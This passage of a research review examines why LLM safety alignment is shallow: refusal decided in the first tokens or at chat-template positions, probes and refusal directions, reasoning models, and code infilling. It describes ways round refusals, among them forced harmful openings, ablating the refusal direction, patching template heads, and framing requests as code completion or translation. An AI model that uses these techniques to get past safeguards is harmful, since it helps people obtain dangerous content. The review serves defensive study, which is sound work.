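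An average probability of 0.5 can also come from a mixture of tokens near 1 and tokens near 0, and those near 0 would produce large gradients. Much of what the model learns from those tokens is probably wording, because SFT rewards the exact phrase in the example, even if the base model would have refused equally well in other words. Training on later tokens may then change the model noticeably without making it safer, so this soft version is a better explanation for why late training adds little safety than for why late positions would hardly change.

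The theorem also holds only if the total distance that the weights move is limited. It allows any fixed number of training steps, but the permitted step size shrinks as that number grows. Lyu and colleagues don't measure whether real safety training stays within that limit.

Bach and colleagues propose a different cause, that early tokens influence every later prediction and so collect gradient from more terms of the loss.

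### Depth as a Markov chain

*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu et al., 2025) describes depth with a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A language model is a Markov chain if the state is the whole text so far. Some states are refusals, some are harmful, and a matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Q can be used to calculate the chance that a response ever reaches a harmful state.

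The NeurIPS 2025 version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, defines safety depth as an output position, chosen by the developer, where the model refuses. Kao and colleagues assume that fine-tuning adds a term αγᵗB to the Markov chain's transition matrix at each step t. The matrix B raises the chance of staying in a refusal state, α sets the step size, and γ, which is below 1, shrinks the term at later steps. Their main theorem gives a number of steps after which a refusal state is nearly absorbing, so that the chain leaves it with probability at most δ.

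In Kao and colleagues' worked example, the chain initially has a 0.7 probability of staying in the refusal state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.081, the theorem requires 65 steps. But adding up the steps takes that probability past 1 after only six steps and to about 1.43 after 65, which makes the probability of leaving negative. Kao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and normalise the matrix in their numerical experiments. The 65 steps are therefore not a realistic estimate of how much training a refusal needs.

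The chain is useful for describing recovery as a chance that recurs at every token, and for calculating the total chance over a long answer. It doesn't explain why training changes the early tokens most, because B is an input to the chain. Kao and colleagues choose B to strengthen refusal, and nothing in the chain determines at which positions real training would do so.

They also assume that a response containing a refusal can never become harmful, which is too strong for real models. The Llama-2 base model sometimes gave a harmful answer after the opening "I cannot", and Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal often redirected aligned models too.

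The tests on real models compare training sets and don't measure where the models changed. For Gemma 2B, the average safety score was 0.42 after training with refusals at the start and 0.46 after training with refusals at varying depths. The judge was a model with only one billion parameters, so a difference this small is weak evidence.

### Is harm settled early?

Young's strict horizon can hardly exist in a real chat model, because the model gives every token some probability and so could always break off and refuse. Later tokens therefore carry at least a little harm information, unless the judge would count the response as harmful even with a refusal. Forced openings also suggest that the outcome can remain uncertain for some time. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to fewer than half of the requests when its responses were forced to start with five harmful tokens.

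Young's second result covers cases without a sharp horizon. If the average squared size of sₜ is at most F, the gradient from position t is at most √(F × Iₜ). A position with little harm information therefore has a weak gradient, but the square root makes the limit loose when summed over many positions. Suppose the first token carries 0.10 of the harm information and the next 200 share 0.11 equally. The limit for each later token is about a thirteenth of the limit for the first, but the later limits add up to nearly fifteen times the first. The later tokens of a long answer could therefore, in principle, still receive a strong combined signal.

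Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Shallow Preference Signals* on how early in a response its quality can be detected. They cut the answers in several preference datasets to the first half or less, trained reward models on the shortened answers, and tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions.

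| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 73.8% | 67.6% |
| RLHFlow | 67.3% | 66.2% | 64.4% | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| SHP | 79.1% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 75.9% |

A reward model trained on half of each answer was about as good at safety questions as one trained on full answers. With a quarter of each answer, accuracy fell by about two to seven percentage points. People wrote the answers in SHP, so the pattern doesn't come only from machine-written text.

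This supports the idea that a reward model can often rank two answers correctly from the early part of each. It doesn't show that a handful of tokens is enough, since a quarter of a 300-token answer is 75 tokens. DPO gave a similar result for general chat. Training on the first half of each answer raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 21.5% to 25.2%, about as much as training on full answers did. Training on only the first quarter brought no gain.

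The harm horizon also depends on how the judge grades. If the judge marks a whole response harmful because of one sentence, stopping after that sentence doesn't improve the score, and the later tokens carry no harm information. A judge that gives a lower harm score to an answer that stops halfway would make the later tokens matter, which would shift the gradient to later positions. The derivation covers both cases because it applies to any score for a complete response. Assigning the same total score token by token would make training less noisy but wouldn't change the average gradient.

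### Is shallow alignment optimal?

Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective when harm has a short horizon. The calculation behind the KL curve assumes that λ is small. The KL divergence at position t is then at most proportional to λ²Iₜ, where Iₜ is the harm information at that position, so the trained model's predictions stay close to the base model's wherever there is little harm information.

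Safety training is meant to have a large effect on harmful requests, so a small λ is not very realistic. The objective has an exact solution for any λ if the model can represent any distribution. The best model multiplies the base probability of each response by e^(−λ Harm) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the first k tokens fully determine the harm, every prediction after position k stays the same as in the base model. The main conclusion therefore also holds for a large λ, provided that there is a sharp horizon.

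Without one, the optimum can be quite deep. In the two-token example with λ = 5, if the base model turns back half the time after "Sure", the optimal model turns back 99.3% of the time and still opens with "Sure" in 18% of its responses. If the base model turns back only 1% of the time, the optimal model does so about 60% of the time. Starting from that second base model, following the gradient of expected harm until "Sure" was rare raised the rate of turning back only from 1% to 1.1%.

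So a model's alignment can remain shallow even though the objective favours recovery. Once harmful openings are rare, training has few chances to improve what follows them, and the run may end long before the model nears the optimum. Young notes that the equilibrium result describes the end point of training, not the path to it. If base models sometimes turn back from harmful openings, as seems likely, slow convergence explains shallow alignment better than optimality does.

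The objective also leaves out SFT, which raises the probability of example texts without using a harm score. This is a serious gap because SFT can produce most of the effect of safety training, as it did in the Olmo 3 recipe. Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers both SFT and DPO, so the two explanations may apply to different stages of the same training.

### Shared parameters

The simplest version of Young's KL result treats each position as if it had its own parameters. But a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all chat models, uses the same parameters at every position, so an update that makes "Sorry" more likely as the first token will also change the predictions for the hundredth.

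Young works through this case in an appendix, where the shift in the weights depends on the sum of the gradients from all positions. The KL divergence can therefore be above zero even where Iₜ is zero. Young calls this part of the change incidental and proves that it has no correlation with expected harm past the harm horizon. This follows because the harm is already fixed past a strict horizon, so nothing can correlate with it. The proof doesn't show that incidental changes are harmless, or useless, in a model whose answers could still turn out harmful or not.

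The shared-parameter version fits the measured curves better. Bach and colleagues found a divergence of about 0.5 near the twentieth token, where separate parameters and an early horizon would give a divergence close to zero. Some of that divergence must come from general chat training, which changes style and formatting throughout an answer.

Young proposes a test to separate incidental changes from useful ones. Researchers would start the aligned and base models from the same harmful opening, then measure the KL divergence between them and each model's probability of beginning a refusal at each position. If the changes are incidental, the divergence will be above zero but the two models will be equally likely to begin a refusal. If the aligned model is more likely to do so, training has taught it something about safety at those positions.

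The forced-opening results for Llama-2-7B-Chat come close to this test but are inconclusive, because its base model was not given the same harmful openings.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Moving the decision within the response can test whether position itself matters. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ShallowDefend* while training models to resist harmful requests spread over several messages. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a line stating whether it will comply or refuse, and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards only the last turn of the conversation. In one version, a simple rule checks whether the stated decision is right and whether a reply follows it.

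Under this rule, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average share of safe answers on five sets of such conversations rose from 66.3% to 90.4%. Ma and colleagues then compared the model before and after training, giving it the same instructions both times. The KL divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The largest change was no longer in the first few tokens, which is evidence against explanations based on position alone.

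The result fits Young's analysis well, because the reward depends almost entirely on the decision. It also fits Lyu and colleagues' analysis, because a refusal is easy to predict after a line announcing one. Training only on the tokens up to the decision still gave a strong defence, although the model refused more harmless requests.

To tell these two explanations apart, developers would have to vary predictability and harm separately. They could, for instance, fine-tune one model on refusals with standard wording and another on refusals that all open the same way but continue in varied, unusual language. If predictability limits the late changes, the second model should change much more than the first at late positions. Those changes should do little to help it recover from a harmful opening, because the opening of each refusal had already settled whether the response would be harmful.

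The opposite experiment would keep the text predictable and change the reward. Two models would get the same reinforcement learning except for the judge. One judge would fail any response with harmful content, and the other would give credit for stopping early. Young's formula predicts more change at late positions under the second judge. If the base model is nearly certain of each next token, Lyu and colleagues' result predicts that the probabilities there will hardly change under either judge, because their limit on how much the probabilities respond to the weights doesn't depend on the training objective.

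Starting the sampled responses with harmful openings would test the data explanation. If a shortage of such openings is the whole problem, any model trained this way should learn to turn back. But in the two-token example, the gradient for turning back is q(1 − q), where q is the chance that the model continues the harmful response. The gradient is 0.25 for a model that turns back half the time and 0.0099 for one that turns back 1% of the time, so the second model would at first learn about 25 times more slowly. Young proposes an extra penalty for failing to turn back, which gives positions past the harm horizon a gradient, but this gradient is also weak when the model rarely turns back.

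*Shallow Preference Signals* compared a DPO model with the SFT model it came from on 1,000 general instructions, and their answers also differed most over the first tokens. This pattern alone doesn't favour either explanation, because predictable continuations could produce it for any kind of answer, and so could a reward for general quality that depends mostly on how the answer starts.

All these explanations concern the probabilities of output tokens and leave out what the network computes internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that the internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, even while the model keeps writing it.

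## Is the decision made before the first word?

A chat model processes the whole request before it writes its first token. The network usually has a few dozen layers, and each one updates the hidden state at every token. A hidden state can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so only the last token of the request and the template tokens after it can reflect the whole request. If a refusal is determined before the model writes anything, the evidence should be in the hidden states at those tokens.

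Researchers usually look for it with a linear probe, which takes the hidden state h at one token and computes

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry in h, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability of an outcome such as a refusal. Researchers fit w and b to requests with known outcomes and then test the probe on new requests.

A probe can predict well from information that the network doesn't use. For example, a hidden state might consist of two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but the later layers use only the second, producing a refusal when it is 1. If a disguised harmful request gives the values 1 and 0, a probe on the first number detects the harm while the model complies. Changing the first number wouldn't change the answer. To find out whether the network uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change the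 hidden state and check whether the response changes.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's hidden states over requests it refuses and, separately, over requests it answers. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction. According to the summary in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), removing this one component from the hidden states reliably disabled refusal in chat models and did little harm to their general abilities.

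This is causal evidence, which a probe alone can't give. But refusal may have more than one internal form, since Yamaguchi and colleagues cite later work that found several distinct directions with similar effects. It's also unclear what the direction represents. Harmful requests and refusals nearly always occur together in the data, so the difference between the averages could represent the harmfulness of the request, the model's decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two.

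### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished harmfulness from refusal by looking at a model's mistakes. They compared hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last template token before the answer. At each position, they checked whether the mistakes fell closer to the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused or the cluster of harmless requests that it answered.

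At the last token of the request, requests tended to group by whether they were harmful, even when the model answered a harmful one or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse or answer. The network therefore seems to encode harmfulness at the end of the request and the decision to refuse or answer a few tokens later, before the first word of the response.

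Zhao and colleagues also steered the models by adding a direction to the hidden states while the model ran. Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the effects of the two directions, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. On harmless requests, steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

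The first result is strong, because a direction that merely produced refusals would be unlikely to make a model write "Certainly". The second is weaker, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so steering towards refusal could produce it even if the model's assessment of harm had not changed.

If harm and refusal are separate signals in the model, an attack can suppress one and leave the other. Zhao and colleagues found that some attack prompts lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harm signal largely unchanged. On prompts that use persuasion, a detector they built on the harm signal classified 75% correctly for Qwen2, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that attacks suppress both signals before the model starts writing, so the harm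 signal probably doesn't survive every attack.

### The chat template

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training relies too heavily on the template tokens between the request and the answer, which are the same for every request. They tested six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families with activation patching. They ran each model on a harmful request, replaced part of its internal state with the matching part from a harmless request, and measured how far the model moved towards complying.

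Patching the template positions had a large effect even when Leong and colleagues changed only a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Patching the positions of the request had much less effect. They measured compliance with a probe on the last template token, so this experiment alone doesn't show what the models would write. In a second experiment, they intervened on the template positions while the models wrote their answers, and the models complied with the same harmful requests much more often.

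Some of this is probably unrelated to safety. Chat training always puts the template just before the answer, so it would make sense for the network to collect everything relevant to the answer there. But this still makes a refusal depend on a few fixed tokens, which raises the question of what happens to it hundreds of tokens later.

### Putting the header back

*Any-Depth Alignment* addresses this question by inserting the assistant header again in the middle of an answer. To train the probes, the researchers used 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations from the public collections WildChat and WildJailbreak. They cut the answers at 500 tokens and sampled every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples. At each sampled point, they compared the hidden state at the last written token with that at an inserted header token.

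Probes on the header were right more than 99.5% of the time on held-out conversations. They beat probes on the last written token in every model family, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. In Llama-3.1-8B, the word "assistant" inside the header often gave the clearest signal, while an inserted line break worked far less well.

The harm signal grows stronger as the answer gets longer, partly because 500 tokens of harmful text are usually easier to recognize as harmful than a disguised request. The comparison with the last written token is more informative, since both positions can draw on the same text. That token also carries some information about harm. Leong and colleagues applied probes trained on template positions to the first 50 tokens of answers and got fairly high accuracy in the middle layers.

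*Any-Depth Alignment* builds two safeguards on this result. In the first, called rethinking, software pauses the answer at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy. It inserts the header in the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops the answer; otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer. The second safeguard also inserts the header, but instead of generating text, it runs the network once over the header tokens and uses a probe to determine whether to stop.

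The table shows how both performed on Gemma-2-9B after the model was forced to begin its response with 500 harmful tokens. Self-Defense is a method of asking the model whether its previous response was harmful, and the two Guard models are separate classifiers. XSTest consists of harmless requests that sound alarming.

| Safeguard | Stopped or refused, AdvBench | Stopped or refused, HEx-PHI | False alarms, XSTest |
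|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Self-Defense | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 95.6% | 8.6% |
| Header, rethinking | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Header, probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

The probe stayed near 100% for openings of up to 2,500 tokens on all the open models. The results of rethinking varied more between models. It brought Claude Sonnet 4 back above 95% after 500 tokens but did less well on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where the probe still worked almost perfectly.

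For XSTest, the 14.0% in the first row is the share of requests that Gemma itself refused, while the 0.4% in the last row is the share on which the probe raised an alarm. Someone using Gemma with the probe would still see most of Gemma's own refusals. On seven ordinary test sets, covering mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the probe raised a false alarm on at most 1.8% of questions.

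Rethinking gives better evidence than the probe about how the model works. It uses no trained classifier, and a few formatting tokens cause the model to begin refusing. This shows that the network can use its information about harm late in an answer, even though it normally doesn't. The probe stops more harmful answers, but it was trained on labelled conversations, and its accuracy doesn't show that the model would ever have acted on the same signal.

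Inserting a header at token 500 makes the next token the first of a new turn, which is where safety training taught the model to refuse. The "first few tokens" that matter for refusal therefore seem to be those just after a header, however many tokens came before. This result agrees with the idea that safety training is shallow, and it suggests that the missing part is the link between recognising harm and refusing.

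Fine-tuning also seems to damage that link. After 1,000 steps of training on harmless instructions, the probe still stopped over 99% of harmful answers that began with a 100-token forced opening. After training on harmful text, it stopped about 90% for Gemma-2-9B and nearly all for Llama-2. Each model had a single probe, trained before any of this fine-tuning, so the harm signal must have kept roughly the same form.

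Each check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory because it reuses what the model has already computed. A separate classifier needs nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to process a 10,000-token answer. However, a reader may see some harmful text before the next check, the probe needs access to hidden states, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the checks off.

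### How the training method changes refusal

The studies so far were mostly of finished chat models, whose developers had used different data and methods. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, instead trained three base models themselves, each in three ways. The first was ordinary SFT. The second, reasoning-augmented SFT, had the model write out why a request is safe or harmful before deciding. The third was ORPO, which, like DPO, trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

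For each model, the table gives the share of 420 StrongREJECT prompts that got a harmful answer and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. Some of the StrongREJECT prompts were disguised by encoding or role play.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
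| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues then computed a refusal direction at each layer of every trained model. In all three families, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction under SFT and ORPO was strongest between layers 20 and 29 and then weakened, while under training with reasoning it grew gradually through the network.

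In Llama, activation patching showed that one attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after SFT, and that it worked against refusal. Its effect was −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. With reasoning, most of the effect moved to the MLP of layer 31 (the part of the layer that processes each token's hidden state separately), at +0.90. After ORPO, the effect was spread over many MLPs. In Gemma, by contrast, all components had broadly similar effects after both SFT and ORPO, between +0.24 and +0.47.

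So two models can refuse at similar rates but compute the refusal differently. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method met all three of their goals: refusal spread over many components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. But their comparison is less controlled than they suggest. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a separate set of 11,179 safety prompts, while the other two methods used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 harmless ones. Some of ORPO's advantage against attacks could come from this difference in data. The study also measures depth in layers, and a refusal spread over many layers could still depend entirely on the first words of the answer.

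### Models that reason before answering

In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, Ri and colleagues found little sign that reasoning makes a model less dependent on its hidden state at the start, even though it provides thousands of tokens in which the model could recognise harm and change course. They could predict the outcome from the first thinking token, and they also placed probes along the prompt. The prompt probes were weak over most of the request and improved sharply near its end, which is consistent with the outcome being determined around the template.

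In addition to using probes, the researchers cut the thinking short. For each request they sampled eight thinking traces, kept the first 20% of each, and sampled eight answers from each shortened trace. If q is the share of refusals among a trace's eight answers, then 4q(1 − q) measures disagreement. It is 0 when all eight agree and averages 0.875 if each answer is a coin toss. The measured average was below 0.2 for all four models, roughly what would result if each shortened trace led to its more common outcome 94% of the time.

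The text often suggests more deliberation than takes place. Ri and colleagues had three other language models mark sentences that lean towards refusing or complying. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched from one to the other at least once. When the researchers sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each change, 71% to 92% of the changes had no significant effect on the outcome. About three quarters of them occurred when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome.

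Yamaguchi and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that the reasoning does influence refusal. They sampled five thinking traces for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, and five answers for each trace. Answers to the same request varied much less when they followed the same trace. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation of the compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell to 0.003 when the trace was fixed.

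The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of variation. A probe that reads the prompt's hidden state can predict which requests a model tends to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied why the same request sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer. Suppose a model always refuses 45% of requests, always answers another 45%, and refuses or answers the remaining 10% depending on which reasoning trace it samples. A probe could be right 95% of the time, even though the reasoning fully determines the outcome for one request in ten.

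For such borderline requests, the first sentence of thinking often settled the outcome in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on the same request. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model trained to imitate R1. This looks like a shallow refusal moved from the answer to the start of the thinking. *SafeKey* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model of this kind, where the first sentence after restating the request signalled how the response would go in 86.7% of a sample of only 30 responses.

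GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, settled the outcome of its borderline requests gradually over the trace. OpenAI trained this model to reason about written safety policies and rewarded it for safe results, while the Llama model only imitated finished traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model to produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't affect the outcome. They also note that the models differ in size, so the training method may not be the cause.

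Removing the refusal direction also worked less reliably on reasoning models than on ordinary chat models. It increased harmful answers in all four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, but it typically cut scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems to be harder to separate from the network's other functions.

None of this shows directly that the early hidden state causes the later decision. The nearest evidence concerns a different decision, whether a reasoning model calls an external tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict this decision from hidden states, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning tokens. Steering the hidden state along the corresponding direction changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. This wide range suggests that the early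 signal largely fixes the decision in some settings and influences it only slightly in others. When the decision changed, the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

It is unclear whether thinking makes models safer overall. Ri and colleagues compared answers with thinking on and off, and 70% to 97% of requests kept the same majority outcome. Thinking made three of the models comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking raised the risk in the smallest and largest Qwen3 models but lowered it in mid-sized ones.

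### Training the reasoning or the decision

If thinking has little effect on refusal, training might give it more. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reward the thinking as well as the answer. They first fine-tune a model on examples that assess a harmful request, explain the malicious intent, refuse and offer a safe alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

R = R_sr + α₁R_nm + α₂R_c + α₃R_u.

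R_sr scores whether the thinking assesses safety, R_nm whether both the thinking and the answer avoid harmful content, R_c whether the two agree, and R_u whether the answer gives useful advice. The constants α set the relative weights, and another language model assigns the scores.

Safety training can weaken a model's general reasoning, so Sun and colleagues train on both and adjust the update when they conflict. If gₛ is the safety gradient and gᵣ the reasoning gradient, they replace gₛ with

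gₛ − [min(0, gₛ · gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖²] gᵣ.

The formula changes the safety gradient only when the two gradients conflict, by removing the conflicting part. For example, with gₛ = (1, −1) and gᵣ = (0, 1), the new safety gradient is (1, 0). Sun and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the harm to reasoning, but the guarantee holds only to first order, so larger steps can still harm reasoning somewhat.

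SAVeR² reports better safety and fewer needless refusals than earlier methods on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. This doesn't tell us whether the decision now happens during the thinking, because a model that learns to start with a safety assessment could still settle the outcome in its first sentence. Ri and colleagues give some reason to suspect this. They tested nine other defences, six of which train the model, and none reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals on any of their four models. The trained models also didn't consistently show more changes of mind that affected the outcome. Cutting the thinking short before and after SAVeR² training would show whether that training moves the decision into the thinking.

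Ma and colleagues had their *ShallowDefend* models write down a decision before replying, which makes it easy to test whether the decision affects the reply. When they forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe in every case, even before training. This is why a reward that checks only the decision can make the replies safer.

A probe at the assistant header might still predict the written decision before the assessment begins. If it can, the assessment might be mostly a justification of a decision already made. Much of the thinking in the models Ri and colleagues studied seems to be justification of this kind. The written decision would still be useful, since a simple program can check it and training can target it directly.

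The defence greatly increased over-refusal. With the rule-based reward, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 20.4% of harmless XSTest requests, up from 8.0%, and 54.4% of a second set of harmless requests, up from 33.8%. Qwen3-8B's refusal rates on the two sets rose from 14.8% to 26.4% and from 37.9% to 56.8%. The defence was weakest against conversations written by human attackers, where the Llama model replied safely only 58.5% of the time. Since a written refusal reliably leads to a safe reply, most of these failures probably began with a decision to comply, which means the model hadn't classified the request as harmful.

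## Does the finding hold when a model fills in the middle of a text?

In all the experiments described so far, a model wrote from left to right after a header that marked the start of its turn. In infilling, also called fill-in-the-middle, a model instead fills a gap in an existing text. Code editors use infilling to suggest code at the programmer's cursor, so the first token the model generates may belong on line 40 of a file.

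No published study seems to have measured, token by token, how safety training changes a model's predictions during infilling. The available evidence concerns how models learn to infill and how often they complete harmful code.

### How a model learns to infill

The usual method for training a model to fill in the middle comes from OpenAI. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) cut documents at two random places into a beginning, a middle and an end. They put a marker token before each piece, moved the middle last, and trained the model on the rearranged text by ordinary next-token prediction. The model therefore predicts the middle with both the beginning and the end in its context. An end-of-text token follows the middle, and the model learns to produce it once the middle connects to the end.

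Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks*, illustrate the two common orders with a program that prints a Fibonacci number. With one small correction, it reads:

```
n = int(input())
a, b = 0, 1
for _ in range(n):
    a, b = b, a + b
print(a)
```

Suppose the fourth line is missing. The table shows what the model reads and writes, from top to bottom, in each order.

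| Beginning first | End first |
|---|---|
| Marker for the beginning | Markers for the beginning and the end |
| Lines 1 to 3 | Line 5 |
| Marker for the end | Marker for the middle |
| Line 5 | Lines 1 to 3 |
| Marker for the middle | (no marker here) |
| The model writes line 4 | The model writes line 4 |
| The model writes the end-of-text token | The model writes the end-of-text token |

When the end comes first, nothing separates the beginning from the middle. The model simply continues the beginning, much as it would continue a forced opening, except that it has already read the end of the file. When the beginning comes first, the last token before the model writes is always the same marker. That marker stands where the assistant header stands in chat, but safety training on chats gives the network no reason to connect it with refusing. (Some developers use a slightly different end-first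 order, with a marker just before the middle.)

Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without rearranged documents. Rearranging half of the documents didn't make the models worse at writing from left to right. But fine-tuning an existing model to infill at a similar level took a lot of extra computation. Developers therefore have a good reason to teach infilling early, before any safety training.

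### Why a refusal doesn't fit

A chat refusal comes at the start of the model's turn and nothing has to follow it, but an infilled passage must fit the text on both sides. Inserting "I cannot help with that" between two lines of a program would usually stop it from running, and the phrase would rarely appear there in training data.

The fixed ending also makes a refusal less probable. Write b for the beginning, m for the middle and e for the end. By Bayes' rule,

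p(m | b, e) ∝ p(m | b) × p(e | b, m).

The first factor is the probability of writing m after reading only the beginning, and the second measures how well the end follows from m. Suppose an aligned model that sees only the beginning would refuse 90% of the time and write code 10% of the time. Suppose also that the rest of the program is 1,000 times more likely to follow code than a refusal. The probability that the model fills the middle with a refusal is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 1,000), or about 0.9%. Real networks needn't obey this rule exactly, because they learn to infill and to refuse from different data. But the better a model is at making the middle fit the end, the less likely it is to write a refusal there.

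An infilling prompt also has no user message, assistant header or obvious place for a developer's safety instructions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Completion to Editing*, explain that chat models must use a chat template, which conflicts with the infilling markers. This could greatly affect refusals, which Leong and colleagues found depend heavily on the template tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* restored refusals late in an answer by reinserting the assistant header. Without those tokens, a model might detect that a program is harmful and still complete it.

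### When code models learn to infill

Most models with a published recipe learn infilling before safety training. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Meta. Meta started from Llama 2 and trained the 7B and 13B Code Llama models on 500 billion tokens, rearranging each document with 90% probability and using each of the two orders half of the time. It then fine-tuned the Instruct versions on about 5 billion tokens, including the dialogues that had taught Llama 2 to be helpful and safe.

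*Seed-Coder* (2025) describes an infilling rate of 50% in regular pretraining and 10% in continued pretraining, with the end of the document placed first.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next also learned infilling before fine-tuning, but partly in chat format. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team trained it during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on infilling markers placed inside the chat template and on a search-and-replace format in which the model writes an edit to the file. The report mentions safety data only in the later supervised fine-tuning, and it doesn't say whether any of those examples involved infilling.

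Infilling training can also come after instruction tuning. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) started with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, then trained it on infilling and finally as a coding agent. This later training could weaken the refusals that the model had learned for chat, as Qi and colleagues found with other harmless data.

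Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder base models on a mix of 20,000 search-and-replace examples, 60,000 general instructions and only 100 safety examples. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) applies alignment methods to infilling itself, but to improve the code rather than to teach refusals.

For some current models, the public documentation doesn't make clear whether infilling or safety training came first. IBM's *Granite-4.1-3B* lists infilling among the capabilities of a model that follows general instructions, and *Granite-4.1-30B-Base* lists it for a larger base model, which suggests that infilling came first. DeepSeek's *FIM Completion API (Beta)* offers infilling with deepseek-flash and deepseek-v4-pro but doesn't describe how they were trained to do it. Some completion tools use a base model, which has had no safety training.

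### Refusing to complete harmful code

In *RMCBench*, an early benchmark by Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024), chat models refused less often when a harmful request consisted mainly of code. The benchmark put 473 requests for malicious code to 11 models, which refused 40.36% of the requests made in words but 11.52% of those that supplied malicious code and asked the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language.

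The averages hide large differences between the types of request. The table gives refusal rates for all 11 models together and for three of them.

| Request | All 11 models | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In words, with explicit malicious terms | 60.80% | 88.75% | 76.25% | 75.00% |
| In words, describing only what the code does | 28.43% | 69.61% | 28.43% | 35.29% |
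| The same kind of description, inside a jailbreak prompt | 36.18% | 52.00% | 69.00% | 56.00% |
| Complete malicious code | 15.36% | 28.00% | 35.00% | 13.00% |
| Translate malicious code | 7.29% | 9.89% | 13.19% | 4.40% |

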